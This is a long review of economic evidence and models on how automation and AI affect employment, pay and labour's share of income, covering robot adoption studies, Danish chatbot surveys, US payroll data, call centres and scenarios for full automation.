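If a firm with robots hires 12 people and its rival sheds 30, comparing them would suggest that robots are good for employment, even though the industry has lost 9 percent of its jobs. The comparison is misleading because the robots also affected the rival.

Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found this pattern among French manufacturers. Firms that adopted robots expanded at their competitors' expense, and robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall. Labour's share also fell at the adopting firms, so even their workers received a smaller part of what the firm produced.

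Growing firms are also more likely to buy machines, which makes adopters look even better. Studies of industries or regions avoid much of this problem because they include the firms that lose business to adopters. They are therefore a better guide to total employment. Firm-level studies are more useful to a worker who wants to know whether to worry about automation by their employer or by a competitor.

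However, a region can also take sales from others. If a town with many robots supplies furniture to the whole country, its factories may put people out of work hundreds of miles away, and a comparison of regions will then understate the job losses.

### Gains that everyone shares

Grossman and Oberfield's warning about comparisons between industries applies to all of these studies. The studies leave out anything that affects exposed and unexposed workers equally, such as cheaper goods.

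Suppose automation leaves exposed workers' real pay 12 percentage points behind everyone else's. Each row below fits that finding.

| Change in pay that all workers share | Exposed workers' pay | Other workers' pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15% | +3% | +15% | 12 points |
| +5% | −7% | +5% | 12 points |
| −3% | −15% | −3% | 12 points |

Automation makes everybody better off in the first row and worse off in the last. A researcher who sees only the gap between exposed and unexposed workers cannot tell which row is correct, even with a larger sample. The change shared by both groups could be negative if displaced workers push down pay in other jobs.

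In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) compared 500 groups of workers and estimated that the loss of tasks to automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage differences between the groups since 1980. The groups whose relative pay fell had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

That is strong evidence that automation contributed to inequality between groups, though it leaves out growing differences within each group. It is not evidence that automation caused 50 to 70 percent of the slow growth in typical pay.

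The history of electrification shows that relative and national changes can differ widely. Fiszbein and colleagues found that the labour share fell in the industries and places that benefited most from cheap power, relative to others. Yet they note that labour's share in the country as a whole was rising in the early twentieth century. Electricity may have helped to raise it by creating demand elsewhere, or the rise may have had nothing to do with electricity. They cannot tell which, because their method removes any change common to an industry nationwide or to a whole county.

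Researchers sometimes use estimates of the difference between more and less exposed areas to explain a national total. Boustan and colleagues calculate that machine tools could account for about two thirds of the average 4.7-percentage-point fall in metal manufacturing's share of local employment. This assumes that areas with almost no exposure lost no metalworking jobs to the new tools. If factories in exposed areas became more competitive and took orders from factories elsewhere, the national loss would differ from this estimate.

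To estimate a national effect, economists have to add a model of how exposed and unexposed workers affect each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo's direct comparison of American areas gives losses of jobs and pay from robots about twice as large as their national figures of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent. The national figures are smaller because they allow for the benefit that people elsewhere get from cheaper goods. They therefore depend on assumptions about how much money a robot saves and how widely its products are sold, as well as on what happened to workers in the areas that installed robots.

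## Early evidence on AI and pay: experiments, payroll records and surveys

Pass-through is the fraction of a productivity gain that appears in the pay of the workers concerned. Calculating it requires data on both output and pay, but the best experiments on AI don't measure pay and the best payroll studies don't measure output. A Danish study comes closest to combining the two, and it found no effect on the earnings of people who used AI chatbots up to the end of 2024. American payroll records, which run to mid-2026, show fewer young people getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI but little change in base pay.

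### What the experiments measure

In the best-known study of AI at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent, and less experienced agents gained most, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

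Barr describes an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. AI cut their writing time by 40 percent and improved the quality of their work by 18 percent. The people who had done worst alone improved most.

If AI cut the time needed to write a report by 40 percent, a worker could write two thirds more reports in an hour. But if this kind of writing takes up a tenth of the worker's week, AI saves only 4 percent of the week. Results for a single task are therefore a poor guide to how much AI raises a worker's output across the whole job.

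These studies provide even less evidence about pay. Participants in an experiment usually receive a fixed fee for a few hours' work. In a staggered rollout, the agents with and without the tool work for the same company, often on the same pay scale. If the company raised everyone's pay because of the tool, comparing the two groups would not show the increase.

Larger gains for novices could also raise starting pay and lower experienced agents' pay. If a new agent with AI performs almost as well as one with two years' experience, employers have more reason to hire beginners and less reason to pay extra for experience.

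### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accounting, teaching, software development and customer support. Most people in these occupations negotiate pay with their employer every year, so they had at least two chances to do so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

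Chatbot use depended heavily on the employer. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had tried one at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had tried one and 28 percent used one daily. In those workplaces, 19 percent of workers said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

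Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of chatbots on earnings larger than 2 percent in either direction. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, and other users earned about 4 percent more. But both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and their earnings grew no faster after its release.

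The 2 percent limit on the pay effect does not by itself show that pass-through was low, because pass-through also depends on how much chatbots raised users' output. Up to two thirds of a 3 percent gain in output could have reached users' pay, but at most a fifth of a 10 percent gain.

Workers' own estimates are more informative. Among chatbot users, 97.7 percent said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The average reported effect was between 0 and 0.5 percent, depending on occupation and employer. Humlum and Vestergaard call this an order of magnitude smaller than the reported time savings, which would put pass-through from time savings to earnings at roughly 10 percent or less. But some experiments have found that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. If these users did too, true pass-through would be higher.

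Exaggerated reports of time saved are a less convincing explanation for the lack of pay gains among the heaviest users. People who reported saving at least an hour a day, more than 13 percent of a standard Danish working day, had no detectable gain in earnings. Neither did daily users, or people whose employers encouraged AI use and provided a company chatbot and training.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, they were working more hours in their latest occupation than non-users were, by an average of about 4 percent of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that chatbots raise pay, because people often change occupation to earn more. Comparing these users with non-users who also switched would be more useful. There were too few switchers to affect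 average earnings.

### Young workers in American payrolls

Studies of workers' pay miss any effect on people who never get hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such an effect in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

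| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |
| All ages and occupations | +6% |

If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, it would be at 110 percent of its 2022 level. It is at 89 percent, which is 19 percent lower (89/110 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The 13 percent figure in the first version of the paper is not comparable with these because it came from a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm.

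The difference in young workers' employment came from hiring, which slowed more in exposed occupations, and not from dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay followed similar trends across age groups and levels of exposure.

One likely reason is that employers rarely cut the base pay of existing staff but can easily leave a vacancy unfilled. Another possibility comes from David Autor and Neil Thompson's work on expertise. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, employers need fewer people but pay more for the expertise of those who remain. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these two effects may have cancelled out so far.

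Their data may also miss some changes in pay. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed. A fall in hiring also raises average pay by leaving a firm with a larger share of long-serving staff. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with one employer. These workers' real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of both older and young workers. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure.

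If employment is 19 percent lower than it would have been and pay per person is unchanged, young workers' total pay in these occupations is also 19 percent lower. Some of the people who would have held these jobs will have found work elsewhere, as young women did after telephone exchanges switched to dialling, but the payroll records do not show what all of them now earn.

### Is AI responsible?

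The evidence that AI caused the fall in hiring is suggestive but inconsistent. One of the better arguments that it did uses data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them together with it. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Where working together was more common, young workers saw no such slowdown, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster.

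Rising interest rates or a slump in technology firms would not obviously produce that pattern. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening after interest rates peaked.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, but adjusting for the proportion of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. In a larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good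 at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. That is plausible, but the data cannot show which interpretation is correct.

Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and had already happened by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 points came later and need another explanation.

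The most serious doubt is whether the figures apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from a 5.5-point gap to a 1-point advantage for the exposed group, but even 5.5 points is less than half the ADP figure. The ADP customers in the sample are larger than the average firm. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it comes from recent revisions to the survey.

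Humlum and Vestergaard can test the effect of chatbots directly in Denmark, because they know which employers promoted them. Young workers' employment fell in several exposed occupations there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment, or about a quarter.

Timing does not fully explain why the Danish and American results disagree. The Danish data end a year and a half earlier, and AI has become far more capable since, but the gap in the American ADP data was already large in 2024. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, in which case current AI use would be a poor guide to its effect. The economy could also have weakened in ways that hurt young office workers in both countries.

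Other studies do not settle the question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite government payroll data that show a similar pattern by age and industry, and a Californian study that found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates. They also cite Lambert and Schindler, who found that much of the apparent effect of AI disappears after accounting for remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with ADP data. A Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair judgement on AI's role in the fall in hiring at ADP's customers, but it seems too dismissive of the fall itself, which is large and persistent.

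### Call centres

Customer support is useful to study because it has both a measured productivity gain and several years of employment data. If the number of enquiries stayed the same, a 15 percent gain would let call centres manage with 13 percent fewer agents. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after never doing so between 2009 and 2024.

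Call centre employment began to fall first in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The timing suggests that AI contributed, as do the industry's plans. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the head of its rival TaskUs has said that AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

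Philippine figures seem to contradict this. The Straits Times reports that the country's contact centre and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, puts the increase at 4 percent and notes that the industry's association credits AI with helping the sector. However, Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, notes that job growth is slowing even though revenue is still rising. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million.

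Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes office work such as processing documents, so it can grow even if telephone work does not. Work may also be moving to the Philippines from countries where agents cost more, and AI could speed up that move by making language less of a barrier. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that automatic translation on eBay increased international exports by 17.5 percent, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks something similar may now be happening with services. An American agent could then lose a job to a Filipino agent who uses AI, even though Philippine employment statistics show only growth.

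Outsourcing can also shrink for reasons other than AI. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that the Jamaican industry lost a third of its jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. The head of the industry's trade association blamed low productivity, a shortage of suitable workers and Hurricane Melissa.

Revelio Labs also looked at where call centre workers in middle-income countries go when they change jobs. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Call centres have always had high turnover, so many of these people would have left even without AI. Comparing them with people who left before 2022 would show whether leavers now fare worse on pay.

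### Where the gain could have gone

A hypothetical call-centre agent costs $10 an hour and resolves four issues in that time, so each issue costs $2.50 in labour. With an AI assistant, the agent resolves 4.6 issues an hour, 15 percent more, and the extra 0.6 is worth $1.50 at the old labour cost. The call centre pays the AI supplier 50 cents an hour. Its client, a bank, then negotiates a price cut of 20 cents per issue, worth 92 cents an hour. The call centre keeps the remaining 8 cents, and the agent's pay stays the same.

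Low pass-through therefore does not imply that employers kept the money, and several other explanations are possible.

**The gains may be too small or too recent to show up in pay.** Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, cites a government survey in which only 17 percent of American businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, used AI in December 2025. He also points to evidence from manufacturing that new technology can lower a firm's productivity before raising it, because staff must retrain and managers must reorganise the work.

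Some of the time AI saves also goes into work AI creates. In the Danish survey, about 35 percent of the new tasks that workers attributed to chatbots involved checking AI output or complying with rules about it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of it. When checking and supervision use up the time saved, the employer has no gain to share with workers. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure what whole teams produce rather than ask individuals how much time they save.

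**Pay may depend on the wider labour market rather than on each firm.** An accountancy firm that becomes more productive has little reason to pay its accountants more if they could earn no more elsewhere. Pay would rise only once many firms had adopted AI and were competing for staff, and it would then rise for all accountants, including those who did not use AI. A comparison between users and non-users would miss this increase. However, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations they studied kept a stable 20 percent share of all Danish earnings and hours, so there was little sign of a market-wide change by the end of 2024.

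This explanation also works poorly for people who taught themselves to use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. They could take that skill to another firm, so employers should compete for them. Perhaps employers cannot yet tell which applicants use AI well. If so, starting pay should rise first in jobs where applicants can demonstrate their skill. Researchers could check this in job advertisements and records of new hires.

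The Danish survey gives little support to the idea that workers kept the time AI saved for themselves. Fewer than 10 percent of users said they took more breaks or leisure, while 85 percent said they spent saved time on other tasks and about 30 percent said they spent more time on the same task. People might not admit to taking breaks, so records of computer activity would be a better source. Workers might also accept unchanged pay because AI makes their work more pleasant. If so, they should be less likely to leave for a better-paid job at a firm without AI.

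**Employers, AI suppliers or customers may have taken the gains.** Humlum and Vestergaard could not test this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022, but they found that wage bills had not changed at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If value added at such a workplace rose by 5 percent with no change in the wage bill, a labour share of 60 percent would fall to about 57 percent. Researchers will be able to check for such a fall when later accounts are available.

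Even those accounts could miss gains that go to AI suppliers. If a call centre pays the whole saving to its AI supplier, that money is not part of the call centre's value added, so its labour share stays the same. The fall in labour's share appears only in national figures, as more income goes to AI companies that employ few people. Gains for customers would appear as lower prices, which official statistics for business services often measure badly.

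Call centre operators hold most of the records needed to separate these explanations. They know how many issues each agent resolves, what they pay the agent and the AI supplier, and what the client pays them. Researchers could link those records to tax data on agents who leave, and compare pay and hiring at centres that adopted AI at different times. Researchers would also have to track pay at rival centres, in case one operator's staff gained at the expense of another's.

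## Models of wages under more capable AI

The pay data so far cover AI that speeds up parts of people's jobs, so economists have to use models to work out what would happen if AI could do most or all jobs. Their forecasts range from a productivity gain too small to notice to an economy that doubles every four years while wages stay flat. Most of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how much work AI can do and whether any work is left that only people can do.

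### Small savings on a few tasks

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu estimated that nearly 20 percent of American work tasks are exposed to AI, but assumed that companies could profitably use it for only about a quarter of them. That leaves about 5 percent of all tasks, so the productivity estimate implies an average cost saving of about 13 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the resulting rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

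The formula does not determine what happens to pay. If AI makes people faster at those tasks, the labour share need not change and pay rises with output. If AI replaces people in all of them, the task model with an elasticity of one implies that the labour share falls by 5 percent and average pay by 3.5 to 4 percent.

Forecasts from the same formula differ widely because their inputs differ. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in 2024 and reached a very different conclusion from Acemoglu, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) predicts a gain of about 20 percent over a decade by multiplying the share of exposed tasks (19.9 percent) by labour's share of costs (57 percent) and by a productivity boost of 175 percent, which allows for future improvements in AI models.

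That estimate is too high because the formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64 percent of the labour cost. With that correction, the gain is between 7 and 12 percent, depending on how the formula treats large changes. If companies can profitably use AI for only a quarter of the exposed tasks, the gain drops to 2 or 3 percent. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on where AI is profitable to use as on how capable it is.

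Acemoglu's inputs are now old. The exposure figure comes from a 2023 study, and the figure for profitable tasks comes from research on computer vision, not language models. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Faster research would be one such channel. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that agentic AI, which carries out longer tasks with little supervision, had arrived faster than expected. Acemoglu maintained that companies were still slow to use it in production.

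Productivity data cannot yet settle the matter. American productivity growth has been faster since the end of 2019, but it picked up before language models were useful at work. Acemoglu predicted an AI effect of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which would be too small to detect alongside that acceleration.

### A smaller share of a larger output

In more optimistic models, AI lowers the labour share but raises output by enough to increase pay. Autor and Kausik prove that the labour share that maximises the average wage depends only on capital per worker (see the section on the task model), and they estimate that actual shares are above that level. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent.

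The estimate that pay rises by 2.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in the labour share implies very large productivity gains. Hourly pay equals output per hour times the labour share, so output per hour would have to rise by 3.4 percent for each 1 percent fall. If the labour share fell from 60 to 54 percent, output per hour would have to rise by 43 percent. In the simulation by Moll and colleagues, a somewhat larger fall came with only 11 percent more output. The theorem shows that automation can raise pay while lowering the labour share, but the estimate is a poor guide to how much AI would raise pay.

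Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital:

*Y* = *K*^α × (*H*^ρ + (φ*a*)^ρ)^((1−α)/ρ)

Here *H* is hours of work, *a* is AI capital, φ is the productivity of that capital and *K* is all other capital. The value of ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, which Yango sets at 2. With hours and other capital fixed, 10 percent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, so pay falls behind productivity by about 1 percent.

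AI capital is growing much faster than 10 percent a year. In Yango's production function, doubling AI capital raises output by 12 percent and the wage by 3 percent. A tenfold increase raises output by 64 percent and the wage by 13 percent, while the labour share falls from 53 to 37 percent.

The labour share falls in this model whenever the elasticity is above 1, but the wage falls only if the elasticity exceeds about 3. Yango considers such a high value implausible because it is above standard estimates. But those estimates come from earlier technology, and AI that can do more of a job is presumably easier to substitute for the person who does it. The model therefore gives less reason to expect wages to hold up under more capable AI than under today's AI.

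An ageing population would raise wages, because people who expect to live longer save more, which gives each worker more capital. In Yango's simulation, a 1 percent rise in longevity eventually raises the wage by about 0.14 percent, compared with 0.03 percent for a 1 percent improvement in AI.

### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models AI that takes over a growing share of cognitive work. Displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP grows by 15 percent a year, the labour share drops from 60 to 45 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches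 20 percent.

If the labour share falls by a quarter, output per worker has to rise by a third to keep average pay the same. At 15 percent growth a year, that takes just over two years. Average pay could recover quickly even in the extreme scenario, although the average would exclude everyone who had lost a job.

The researchers also surveyed American adults. The median answers imply that by 2030 AI will raise GDP by 8 percent and reduce cognitive employment by 4 percent.

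### When machines can do every task

Other models cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing they require. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so people's remaining work at first becomes more valuable as machines do more of the rest. But once machines can do nearly every task, people compete with them for the same work, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

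| How automation proceeds | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Grows at nearly the same rate |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rises slightly, then collapses |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | The same, but sooner | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Machines take over most tasks quickly but never the hardest | Keeps growing | Collapses, then recovers from about year 9 |

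With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, a drop of 64 percent. In the cases with full automation, it stays there permanently, so the labour share tends to zero.

Faster investment can restore wages only if there are still tasks machines cannot do. In the last row of the table, wages recover because enough capital accumulates to make people's work scarce again. If machines can do every task, a worker's labour is worth no more than a unit of capital, however much capital is added, so more saving only delays the collapse in wages.

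If the supply of hard tasks never runs out, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the same parameter values, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over more than 18 percent, wages collapse. When a tenth of output goes to the owners of a scarce resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even if machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

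Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from similar assumptions but sounds much less alarming. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, so firms eventually use AI for all of it. Output then depends on the total amount of computing plus the computing that people's work saves.

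In a model where AI can replace any worker, people earn at most what it would cost to replace them. If the computing needed to replace an accountant costs £20,000 a year, the accountant earns no more than £20,000, however rich everyone else becomes. People keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than AI would cost. As the supply of computing grows without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

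On Restrepo's figures, the labour share could take a long time to fall. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and the human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Today's computers could match at most 100,000 brains, and capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion. But replacing a worker may take far less computing than matching a whole brain, so the labour share could fall much sooner.

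Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also proves that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much. The proof assumes that workers in this zone would not need land, energy or other scarce inputs that the AI economy could also use.

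Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply in *Discussion* that the benefit to workers is much less assured. Restrepo's proof compares full automation with no automation, but the economy is already partly automated. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.50 with no automation, 1.40 when machines do 61 percent of tasks, and 0.50 again when they do all of them. Restrepo's guarantee holds, but workers earn almost two thirds less under full automation than in the partly automated economy.

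Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to stop workers from receiving even what the market would pay. In that case, workers would need redistribution to maintain their living standards.

Wages during the transition to full automation also depend on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if firms know how to automate work but lack the computing power, total wages rise throughout the transition and individual wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task in the job.

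### Stagnation, new tasks and unequal losses

In Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), *Data-Driven Automation*, wages can rise for a while and then stagnate because AI learns from the data that people generate as they work. If tasks are complements, the economy keeps needing the tasks that AI does badly, and that work generates the data AI needs to improve. Complementarity therefore eventually exposes all of workers' tasks to automation, although economists usually expect it to protect them. If tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another, AI can instead stay concentrated in the areas where it already has the most data. People then keep the rest of the work, and their wages grow without limit.

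In this model, the move to full automation is slow if the capital stock is fixed. For example, if the share of tasks left to people halved each time the elapsed time doubled, it might take ten years to fall from 40 to 20 percent and forty years to fall from 10 to 5 percent. If capital can accumulate, growth becomes explosive but wages still stagnate, so labour's share of income must tend to zero.

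The labour share does not have to fall that far if some work always remains. In Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it settles at about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks and about 60 percent if new tasks balance the automated ones. Output is slightly lower with more new tasks because workers save a smaller share of their income than owners do, which reduces investment. The number of new tasks is Wossnig's assumption, so the simulation illustrates their effect but does not predict how many will appear.

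Average wages can also hide large losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. People whose work AI can replace, such as customer service agents and routine coders, lose pay in absolute terms. Doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but cannot replace see their pay grow in line with GDP. Engineers and researchers who can build AI do better still. If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more, so other firms adopt AI more slowly. Slower adoption reduces the losses but also means less output.

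In this model, the pay gap between people who can build AI and people it replaces depends only on how productive AI is, not on the size of either group. Training more engineers would therefore not narrow the gap, although it would help the people who became engineers.

| Model | Main assumption | Output | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | AI saves a little on 5% of tasks | Up 1.1–1.6% in ten years | Small change | Small change |
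| Autor and Kausik | The labour share is above its wage-maximising level | Rises steeply | Rises | Falls |
| Yango | AI is a good but imperfect substitute for labour | Rises | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Grows 15% a year | Depends on how long the boom lasts | Falls from 60 to 45% |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Machines can do every task | Grows 18% a year | Collapses, then stays flat | Tends to zero |
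| Restrepo | AI can do all work, and computing keeps growing | Grows with computing | Cannot exceed the cost of replacing a worker | Tends to zero |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Work generates the data that automates it | Grows explosively | Rises, then stagnates | Tends to zero |
| Wossnig | Some work always remains | Rises several-fold | Probably rises | Settles at 40–60% |

### Does the historical pattern carry over?

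Average pay in Britain and the United States eventually rose after machines took over spinning, weaving and farm work. People who expect the same from AI are relying on several conditions that held then, and AI weakens some of them more than others.

**Past machines were narrow.** A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts, so most other work was safe from it. AI is much broader. Barr points out that earlier machines and software followed explicit rules, whereas AI learns from examples and so can do work that nobody knows how to write down as rules. He adds that within a few years AI models have matched or beaten people on ever harder tests, including competition mathematics and doctoral-level science. High test scores do not mean AI can do a whole job, but they leave fewer clear examples of something only people can do.

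In the past, people took on the new tasks that technology created, and David Autor still expects it to create work for them. In a Wall Street Journal debate in June 2026, summarised in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, he argued that technology complements workers as well as automating tasks. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for AI models, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether it is good enough. If AI can do each of those steps, it can also do the new job. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one proves right depends on whether there will still be things that people can do and AI can't.

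Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings as well as replace the engines. Generative AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as personal computers did after 1984, according to research that Barr cites, but most companies that use it are still experimenting. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In February 2026, Barr thought the evidence fitted gradual adoption better than a "jobless boom", but did not rule out the latter.

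A faster transition would not necessarily be worse for workers. Handloom weavers suffered partly because their trade took decades to disappear. A collapse in pay that ended after nine years, as in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, would harm workers less over their lifetimes than Engels' pause did. But governments and schools would have much less time to respond, and the recovery might not come.

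In Allen's account of Britain, wages could not rise until decades of profits had paid for enough machines and buildings. AI also needs expensive data centres and power stations. Barr cites an estimate that they will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and warns that electricity shortages could delay them.

But AI capacity can grow much faster than spending on it. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000 percent a year. Each dollar bought roughly nine times as much AI output as it had the year before. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper so quickly. Annual improvement in processor performance slowed from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and most of the later efficiency gains in language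 models came from better algorithms, which also have limits.

### Bottlenecks and human service

Earlier mechanisation left bottlenecks, which could still protect workers under AI. If AI does half the steps in a project instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the project takes half as long, however capable the AI is. People who do the slow steps are then scarce and well paid. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that such "weak links" will slow AI-driven growth. Tom Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could still take off if automation advances fast enough.

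Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, is closer to Davidson's view. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years. If Korinek is right, bottlenecks might protect pay only briefly. Restrepo thinks AI will eventually do all bottleneck work, though he does not predict when.

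The other possible protection is that people may want humans to provide some services even if AI can. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which would lose its point without human effort. They also note that as people become richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after machines can do everything if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

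Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on human workers. He asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child the best medical care because an AI provided it. Nineteenth-century customers who could choose between handmade and factory cloth usually bought the cheaper cloth, but medical care may differ because a patient may value a nurse's company as well as the treatment.

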